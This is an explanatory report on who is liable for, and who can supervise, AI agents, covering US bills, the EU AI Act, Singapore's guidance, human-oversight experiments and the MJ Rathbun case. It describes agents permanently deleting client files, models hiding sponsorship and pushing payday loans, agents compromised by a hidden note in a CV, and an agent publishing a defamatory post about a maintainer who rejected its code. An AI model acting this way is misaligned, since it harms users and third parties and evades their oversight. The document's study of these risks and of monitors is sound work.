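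If courts did extend the ruling to such an agent, possibly neither the user nor the developer would be guilty of hacking. The sleeping user would have accessed the computer without knowing it, and the developer might have known of the risk but not accessed anything. This problem doesn't arise in the overnight case because the agent had permission to use the shared drive, so deleting the files, though damaging, was probably not hacking.

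### Who would pay under the bills in Congress

The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that President Trump has also said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

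On 9 October the White House's AI task force told companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and to remedy "any and all harm". It didn't specify what would happen to a company that refused. Bessent's principle would put the cost on developers, but existing law does not clearly do that. Eastland reports that few precedents address who must pay for damage done by a rogue agent, and that a model's behaviour depends on both its developer and the person who deploys it.

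Members of Congress have proposed three ways to make the law clearer. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, is behind two of them.

| Proposal | Who could be liable | On what basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Operators and developers | Reckless use of an agent; failure to build reasonable safeguards against hacking | Announced 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Harm caused by their agents, even if they took reasonable care | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |
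| AI LEAD Act (Hawley and Durbin) | Developers, with separate rules for deployers | For developers, failure to take reasonable care | Introduced in September 2025 |

Of the three bills, only the AI Agent Accountability Act is aimed specifically at hacking, and only it would clearly create criminal liability. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. An operator is whoever runs the agent, which could be an ordinary user. Developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

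Absent users' liability will depend heavily on the bill's exact wording for operators. If prosecutors must prove that the operator knew what the agent would do, almost no one who was asleep could be convicted. But before the bill appeared, Hawley described it as covering "reckless deployment" by users, according to Roll Call. That could include someone who saw an agent break into one system and still left it running overnight. Developers face a stricter test, because a company can fail it through ignorance.

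The CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) would place the heaviest burden on developers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan wants to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. This comes close to the strict liability that Ohm recommended. If the final text covered lost data, the client could recover from the developer without proving anything about the user's instructions or the agent's design. The user would have little to fear from the client, and so less reason to be careful.

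The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, which would settle whether software counts as one. The client would still have to prove that the developer had failed to take reasonable care, for example by designing an agent that could permanently delete files without asking. The section headings in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* text refer to harm to a "business or consumer", so a company that lost its records might fare better than under the European directive. The bill also addresses "unconscionable" limits on liability, which could stop developers from using their terms of service to avoid paying.

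Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's approach would set back American AI and the wider economy. The cost to developers would depend on the approach Congress chose. A duty of reasonable care would mostly affect companies that had skipped an obvious safeguard, while the CLAIM Act would also make careful companies pay for accidents their precautions didn't prevent.

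Neither these proposals nor Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act had become law by mid-October 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Until Congress acts, a client in this position will mostly depend on state law, and its safest claim is still the one against the consultancy it hired.

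## When must a company watch in the user's place?

The consultancy in the overnight case may have to pay its client for the deleted files, but only once the files are gone. A duty to supervise the agent would apply earlier, while somebody could still stop the deletion. One reason to give that duty to a company is that a sleeping user can't perform it. Another is that several companies influence what the agent does in ways the user can't see.

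### The agent's other masters

A buyer acting for a merchant takes orders from the merchant, but an AI agent combines its user's orders with instructions from other people. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, traces these instructions through the supply chain. One company trains the model and so shapes how it reasons. A host runs the model and may filter its inputs and outputs. The agent's developer adds standing instructions and the software that lets the model act. Outside tools, such as a hotel search service, feed it information. The user contributes a sentence or two and has no contract with most of these companies.

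Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls developers the "shadow principals" of an agent because they influence it persistently and extensively while it supposedly acts for the user. Lee adds that this influence is obscured and incomplete. Stocker and Lehr (2025) had used the phrase more broadly a few months earlier, in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, to include platforms and advertisers.

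Agency law allows a human agent to serve two principals, such as the buyer and the seller of a house, if both give informed consent. That rule helps little here, because a user can't give informed consent to instructions that nobody has shown them. Lee concludes that agency law currently lacks adequate tools for dealing with developers in this position, but would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

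### When a seller pays the agent's maker

Suppose the hotel in the overnight case pays the agent's developer a commission on each booking. In the morning, the user sees only that the agent booked an expensive room. The agent may have misunderstood "a good hotel", or the developer may have set it to prefer hotels that pay commissions. A human agent who took a secret commission would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires agents to put the principal's interests above their own. Such a breach is harder to spot with software. Goodman (2026) points out in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that it may be difficult to tell an honest mistake about a consumer's tastes from self-dealing.

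AI models can steer people effectively. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a conversational AI agent. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored without telling participants. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when the search engine gave those books better placement, and 61.2% when an AI model tried to persuade them. Most didn't notice the steering, and labelling the books "Sponsored" made no significant difference. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, participants' accuracy at detecting it fell below 10%.

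These people were reading the recommendations, so a rule requiring users to pay closer attention would do little to keep an agent loyal.

Models will also follow a company's commercial instructions at the user's expense. Cheong and colleagues report that Wu, Liu and colleagues tested 23 models, and that most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Most even promoted payday loans when instructed to in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see.

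Users do have one defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test of twelve models in which a user's request of about thirty tokens for a table removed every model's preference for sponsored products, except when the products were harmful. An absent user could add such a request before leaving the agent to work, but would have to know about it. A table of hotels is also less useful if the agent books a room before anyone has read the table.

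Ad money sometimes goes to someone other than the agent's developer. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined servers that supply tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It found evidence of advertising on only 579 of 101,363 open servers (0.57%), but could not cover servers that require a login. On about half of the servers that returned ads, the operator had inserted them. Only 9.3% of the ads were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and 64.9% of the ad links hid their destination.

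Even when an ad is labelled, the user sees the label only if the model includes it. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard tag for each ad, which the user's app could display regardless of what the model writes. Such advertising is rare, so it is unlikely to explain any particular bad booking. But a developer could check the agent's tools for ads much more easily than a hotel guest could.

### The user still chose the task

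Developers can reply that the user decided to travel, chose the agent and got the room, while the developer didn't know about the trip until the user mentioned it. Someone who takes the benefit of a delegated task should also accept its burdens. The UN's model law on automated contracting also treats who benefited as relevant when deciding whose act something was.

This is a good argument for holding the user to the booking but a weaker one for making the user supervise, because benefiting from an agent's work doesn't help anyone see how the agent does it. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies for unreliable human agents, may not work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

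A company also struggles to interpret a model's decisions, but it can run automatic checks on every action at any hour, and it knows which instructions and commissions it has added. It can therefore watch for accidents such as the deletion better than the user can. It is a doubtful judge of the agent's loyalty to the user, because it profits from the favouritism it would be looking for, so somebody outside the company needs to set the duty of loyalty and check compliance.

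### Europe's human overseer

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a company to name a person who oversees an AI system. The duty applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment, education and access to essential services. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 14 human oversight deployer requirements* explains that Article 14 requires developers, whom the Act calls "providers", to design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are running and interrupt them. *Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

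If the consultancy were in the EU, it would be a deployer. But booking hotels and tidying folders are not high-risk uses, so neither article would require it to have anyone oversee the agent. It would probably need someone to oversee an agent that screened job applicants.

Private users don't have the duty, because *Article 3* doesn't count them as deployers. A separate provision exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when their use is purely personal (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

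Suppose a parent leaves a recruitment agent running overnight to rank applicants for a nanny job. The agent's developer would have to build in a way to stop it, but the Act wouldn't require anybody to be ready to use it. The exclusion of private users is understandable, since few households could appoint a trained overseer. But the Act doesn't pass the duty on to the developer, so a private user's agent has no designated human overseer. The applicants could lose out even though they had no say in the arrangement. Recital 13 of the Act acknowledges that using a system may affect people other than the deployer.

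It can also be hard to tell where private use ends. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies freelancers and small business owners as difficult cases. A freelancer might ask an agent to arrange one trip for both a client meeting and a weekend at the beach.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing them came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that some systems will get a grace period.

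Europe also has a code of practice for companies that build general-purpose models. Gardhouse and Oueslati's *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* criticises the code for acknowledging the risks that emerge only when several agents interact, but giving no guidance on whether model developers have any responsibility for them. If the hotel's agent had talked the user's agent into a more expensive room, it would be unclear which company should have been watching the conversation.

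### A duty of loyalty in Congress

Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would cover many of the everyday errands that Europe's oversight duties leave out. It would give people a right to send agents to large online platforms, defined as those with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month. Goodman gives the example of an Amazon customer, who could send an agent of their choice to shop there. If the customer used Amazon's assistant Alexa instead, Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa served the customer's interests rather than Amazon's.

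The draft sets out duties for these agents:

- An agent may not benefit itself to the user's detriment or cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm.
- It may not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.
- It must show the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person.
- It may not hand its authority to another company's agent unless the user has expressly authorised this.

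The draft requires the company that offers the agent to take "reasonable measures" to make the agent comply. A pattern of violations counts against the company. The company must also register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before its agents can use the platforms' special interfaces. The FTC may let companies certify themselves at first, but it or an independent certifier must then evaluate each registration within 180 days. The FTC can remove companies whose agents break the rules.

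Under the draft, no contract, terms of service or "form of user consent" can waive or limit these duties. A user who switched on "Allow all actions" before bed would have given the agent permission to act, but the company would still have to make it act carefully. If the agent could see the user's past bookings, booking a room at three times the usual price might well breach the user's reasonable expectations.

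The user would still owe the hotel because, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted, the draft bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. The draft lets users complain to the FTC, but the agency might not act over a single bad booking. The FTC would also have to set up a working group on harm from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". The group's task is to protect businesses and the government, and the draft doesn't mention consumers.

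According to Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a company might still earn commissions from affiliate links if its agent didn't put its own interests above the consumer's. The FTC would therefore have to determine why an agent chose one hotel over another. Goodman doubts that anyone can do this reliably yet, because an agent's account of its reasoning may not be trustworthy. Goodman also regards the decision to publish a discussion draft as a tacit admission of the problem. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties could push companies towards subscriptions and flat fees, which would reduce the temptation to put their own interests first.

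The draft also counts people who run an agent for their own use as providers, so they would, oddly, have to register with the FTC and take reasonable measures to protect themselves from their own software.

Unlike the European rules, the draft does not require a company to appoint a human overseer. A company could probably comply by using spending limits, automatic checks and good testing, even if none of its staff were watching the agent.

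### How Singapore divides the work

Singapore's government launched guidance on AI agents at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It is advice to organisations, not law. IMDA starts from the principle that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. They can't pass this accountability to a supplier, although IMDA recognises that model developers, platforms, toolmakers and app developers all contribute to the result.

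Within an organisation, IMDA suggests dividing the work among four groups.

| Group | Examples of its responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Senior decision makers | Decide what agents may be used for and which data they may reach |
| Product teams | Design and test agents, monitor them after launch and teach people to use them |
| Cybersecurity teams | Set minimum security measures and look for weaknesses |
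| Users | Use agents responsibly, attend training and report problems |

The accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore divides the work in a similar way for an agent that drafts reports. One person is accountable for whether the firm should use the agent for this purpose and whether human oversight is adequate. A technical team watches for changes in the underlying model so that users don't have to. Users check each draft before relying on it.

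Under this approach, the consultancy's managers would be responsible for having connected the agent to client files, and the user for the vague instruction. IMDA says accountability "also extends" to users, but expects the organisation to first tell them what the agent can do, what they are responsible for and whom to contact if it malfunctions.

IMDA accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent. It recommends that agents get human approval at chosen points, especially before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Its examples of irreversible actions include permanently deleting data and making payments. Choosing a delivery route twice the typical distance is an example of an unusual action. The overnight agent would have needed approval for the deletion and the hotel payment, and the price alone might have been unusual enough to require it.

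IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if the agent can't reach a supervisor. This suits an absent user well. The files would have stayed where they were, and the hotel booking would have waited until morning. Nobody at the consultancy or the developer would have had to watch the agent overnight, although the user might have lost the room to another guest.

The rule works only if the request for approval happens. IMDA therefore prefers fixed controls in the surrounding software to instructions that the agent has to interpret. If the shared drive itself blocks unapproved deletions, the protection doesn't depend on how the agent interprets "tidying".

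The main weakness of the guidance is that companies can ignore it. It is also written for organisations, so it helps private users only if the company selling them an agent follows it. IMDA says one organisation can fill several roles, and a company that runs an agent for the public on its own servers could reasonably count as both the agent's developer and its deployer. On that reading, the company would remain accountable for a private user's agent, whereas the European rules put nobody in charge of overseeing it.

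### What terms of use can change

Companies can also state in their terms who is acting for whom. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) reviewed the terms of companies offering agents that make transactions and found that terms stating an agency relationship were already in use. Under such terms, the customer "could be the principal" and the company, not its software, would be the agent. Unlike software, the company can consent to the job and pay damages, and it would normally owe the customer loyalty and care.

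The customer would still have to be careful the next morning, because under agency law a principal who accepts an unauthorised deal after learning about it can become bound by it. Lawyers call this ratification. The customer would probably ratify the booking by staying in the room.

Marketing is a poor guide to who must supervise an agent. OpenAI tells users of Dots that they are in control, but users can have control without having a duty to watch. A clause that gave them this duty might decide a dispute between them and the company, but it wouldn't bind outsiders such as the client. Under Senator Mark Warner's draft, it also wouldn't free the company from its own duties.

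Business customers may be able to negotiate their contracts. IMDA tells organisations to make sure their contracts with suppliers state clearly who has which obligations, and suggests reconsidering whether to use the agent if there are gaps. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies' lawyers to insist on terms covering security, logging, notice of incidents and liability. Someone who pays $20 a month for a personal agent will usually have to accept the terms as written.

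## How well can people supervise a machine that rarely fails?

A company that has to appoint someone to oversee an AI agent needs a person who can do the job. Psychologists have studied how well people monitor machines since the 1940s, beginning with radar. They found that people miss more problems the longer they watch, and stop checking machines that usually work. Recent experiments with AI agents have mostly found the same, though some ways of arranging the supervision help.

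### Two hours in front of a clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had young servicemen watch a pointer on a blank clock face for two hours. The pointer moved one small step each second, and the men had to press a key whenever it moved two steps at once, which happened twelve times every half-hour at irregular intervals. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second, and only slightly more after that. A telephone message urging them to do better temporarily restored their performance, so tired eyes were probably not the main cause of the decline.

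In her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers of factories and cockpits automate what they can and leave people to step in when the automation fails. But supervisors who no longer do the routine work lose the experience they need to intervene, as Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues note in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). Someone whose agent has tidied the shared drive for a year may no longer know which folders matter. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer is given a job because it decides faster than a person, nobody can properly check its decisions as it makes them.

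People also rely too much on automation when they are busy. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system looked for faults and sometimes missed one. After about 20 minutes, people caught far fewer of the faults it missed if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had kept changing. When looking for faults was their only task, they did well either way. An agent's user nearly always has another task, because people use agents to free themselves for other things.

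### How long drivers take to return

A Level 3 driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. This is an easier job than Mackworth's servicemen had, because the car alerts the driver when help is needed. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It measures takeover time from the car's signal to the driver's first deliberate use of the steering wheel or brake. One analysis it cites covers 520 average takeover times from earlier experiments, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

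The overall average takeover time is well within the ten-second minimum in the United Nations regulation on lane keeping. But some drivers need far longer than the average, so a countdown based on it would be too short for those most likely to crash. A driver may also start to move the wheel before understanding the traffic.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers took longer to take over from an automated car if they were holding a device or doing something visual, such as watching a film. They were faster when the request came as a sound or vibration, when they had already practised a takeover in the experiment, and when the situation was urgent. Some of the slow times may therefore come from drivers who saw no reason to hurry.

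According to Liang and colleagues, drivers do better when the countdown gives them somewhat more time than they need, but worse when it is much too long. Drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it.

### Ninety-seven approvals out of a hundred

An AI agent can usually wait longer than a car for a person's response, but it may request one far more often. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, was designed to request its users' approval before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

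That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they can say no. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off altogether.

Users also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, summarised by jc-aiwiki, a website of notes on AI, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it at least 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from checking each step to intervening when something looks wrong, which may be a sensible way to supervise but requires them to be present.

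Growing trust is only one possible reason people review an agent's actions less closely. In *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic noted that manual approval was the default, so some people may simply have been changing the settings to suit themselves. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts because they were tired or short of time. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

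Approval prompts can themselves contribute to poor supervision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, for example, but approving it allows any code in that file to run.

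### Who notices a planted danger?

Anthropic tested manual approval by hiring 1,053 people for a coding study. They knew it was a study but not which part of their behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

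Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a program that blocks commands it classes as harmful, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

A catch rate of 13.6% is hard to defend as a safeguard, even though the testers had no code of their own to lose and Anthropic was justifying a commercial decision to replace most prompts with this reviewer. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, users with that catch rate would have to answer about 7,350 requests for each dangerous one they stopped. At five seconds per request, that would take about ten hours.

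People do little better when an agent has been compromised to work against them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV biased the agent's recommendation. Only 8.6% of people noticed anything odd when they were given just a general warning at the start, compared with 20% when a reminder appeared beside every answer and 25% when an alert interrupted their work. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for these groups, so the benefit of the added warnings is uncertain, but at least three-quarters of people in every group missed the problem.

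Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 participants six short programming tasks each and an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Participants readily noticed a fault when an automatic check failed and exposed it, but they fixed only 28 of 71 faults in code that passed the check.

In 65 of those 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but often not the kind that could reveal the fault. For example, one program ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the fault but misread it. Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 solutions that still contained a hidden fault.

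A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. The second figure comes from six people, so the difference may be much smaller than it looks.

One experiment had more encouraging results. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people used websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. They did half the tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, doing the rest. People avoided the manipulation more often with the agent in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. They often stopped the agent because it had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, even if they hadn't recognised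 the trick. However, they reported noticing fewer tricks than when they worked alone. The experiment also didn't include an unsupervised agent for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from Operator itself rather than from people supervising it.

### Summaries, plans and fewer prompts

If people miss errors because they see too much or too little information, a better display should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

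In the first study, participants could edit the agent's plan before it started, watch it browse the web and take over at any time. They also ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping basket and believed this, but the basket held two.

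Approving a plan couldn't prevent these errors because they arose while the agent was carrying out the plan. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite research by He and others in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. Claude Code's users reject many plans, which shows that they read the plans but not that they find the mistakes in them.

For the last study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether finished answers were right, and their judgments were correct 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the old one. That difference is too small to mean much in a group of 12. They found errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale,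 possibly because a list of green ticks reassured them.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had more success by changing the approval request. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. That request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file came from. The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the request, and each person made 12 decisions.

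| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. It did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps. The better requests also took about twice as long to answer as the short one, and few people would accept that extra time a hundred times a day.

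An experiment with people outside the software industry suggests that asking less often isn't enough to make up for that. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated agent through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. In another group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and left people to decide on the other ten, which included all seven they should have refused. They blocked 53.9% of those seven.

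A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Of the 29 people in this group who were asked about permanently deleting an old timesheet, 17 agreed, compared with 12 of the 34 who had to approve everything. Perhaps setting rules had already made them feel protected. Yan assigned some late recruits to this group directly rather than at random, so the comparison is imperfect. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

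Choosing when people check an agent's work can also help. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people correct an agent's mistakes either at the end of a task or at selected points along the way. Checking along the way cut the total time by 13.54%, because people could fix an error before the agent built on it, and 81% preferred it. Saving time this way would not necessarily make people better at noticing errors.

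### Subjects who were told to look

Researchers had asked nearly all these people to sit at a screen. The participants also met far more problems than most users would. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, as were seven of Yan's 18 actions. Anthropic planted only one dangerous command in each session, which is closer to ordinary use, and its testers had the lowest success rate of the three groups. The tasks differed too much to prove that rarity was the cause, but the result is what one would expect from Mackworth's and Parasuraman's work.

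The experiments could also underestimate how well people supervise, because nobody in them stood to lose a client or pay for a hotel. A user might look more carefully at a request to delete their own work. Anthropic's usage data comes from real projects, but a logged approval doesn't show whether the user read the request.

None of these studies measured whether people answer a request better when it wakes them, or when it has waited until morning, than when it interrupts their work. The closest is the last of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, in which participants imagined returning to a finished task. They misjudged about a quarter of the answers, despite spending almost four minutes on each.

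### Blaming the nearest person

When supervision fails, the supervisor is easy to blame. The term "moral crumple zone", which Koopman uses for drivers, comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In a 2019 article, Elish described how a person who had little control over a system takes the blame when it fails, while the technology keeps its reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening, made the accident worse, and received much of the blame. The participant who believed the agent's log about the shopping basket made a similar mistake, with much less at stake. The case of Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash, is harder because watching the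 road was her job.

Elish's argument still leaves some supervisors at fault, such as someone who chooses to switch off all the permission checks to save time. But most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so a user who does the same is behaving normally, and a company that relies on users to stop such commands has a poor safeguard. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* argues that unless somebody assigns responsibility in advance, it falls on end users, who are the least able to manage the risk.

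In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, and that the policies therefore do harm. They make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, because the agency can point to the human who will supposedly catch its errors. The agency and the vendor can then blame that human for what goes wrong.

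The same could happen with AI agents. An approval prompt lets a developer tell customers that they are in control, and may make an unreliable agent look safe enough to sell. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay aware of people's tendency to over-rely on machines. But a warning helped few of Li and colleagues' participants, which suggests that awareness offers little protection.

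Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review. That is a high standard for a tool that books hotels. More modestly, a developer could plant some dangerous requests and publish how many its users refuse, as Anthropic did.

### Alarms that people can use

The best reply to Green is that people supervise badly under particular conditions, and designers can change those conditions. Mackworth's servicemen had to find the signal themselves, which is harder than waiting for an alarm. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most of the hidden faults but readily noticed the ones that an automatic check had exposed. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people almost always examined what the agent was doing when it explicitly prompted them, for example before placing an order.

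An alarm is most likely to work if it is rare, explains what is about to happen and comes early enough for somebody to stop it. Yan's results suggest that rarity alone isn't enough, since people who received fewer requests still approved many bad ones. Nobody has yet tested all these conditions together on people who were busy with something else for weeks.

Keeping alarms rare requires letting software decide the clear cases. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that tracked where each file came from and blocked any action that broke the user's instructions or that it couldn't assess. With one agent, the monitor reduced harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 simulated attacks, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100. They suggest that people decide the cases where the monitor lacks evidence. Anthropic's system returns control to the user after blocking three actions in a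 row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

Supervision can also begin before the agent starts work. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers set limits in advance and plan with their agents, as well as watching them work and reviewing the results. A person can set limits and review results without watching the agent work.

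In the overnight case, the default refusal that Singapore's IMDA recommends would have left the request for the user to review in the morning. The request would need to include the client's name and a warning that nobody could restore the files, because the user would probably approve one that said only "Allow cleanup of shared folder?" It would also need to stand out from routine requests. If the user had to get through 50 of those first at 8 a.m., they would reach it in much the same state as Anthropic's testers late in a session, when the testers caught about one in 20 dangers.

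## How can an outsider tell whose agent it is?

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. Yao uses the case to test rules for dividing blame among users, deployers and developers. But for about six days Shambaugh couldn't find anyone to blame. Rules about who should supervise an agent or pay for the harm it causes are of little use to an outsider who can't tell whose agent it is.

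### Six days without an owner

An AI agent called MJ Rathbun had an account on GitHub, where programmers share code and propose changes to each other's projects. It proposed a small change to make Matplotlib faster. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code, and that its maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. He closed the request. According to Willison (2026), the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

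From public GitHub data, Shambaugh worked out that the agent had been active day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. The continuous activity suggested that software was doing the work, but it didn't show who had started it. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers, so no company had a list of all its users.

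Shambaugh asked people with OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs. Since anyone could have claimed it, he asked the owner to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. That would have proved control of the agent without revealing the owner's name.

Somebody came forward in mid-February, but anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, this person had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and rotated between models from different companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. In a statement that Shambaugh quotes, they said that when the agent told them about comments on its work, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". They left the agent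 running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why.

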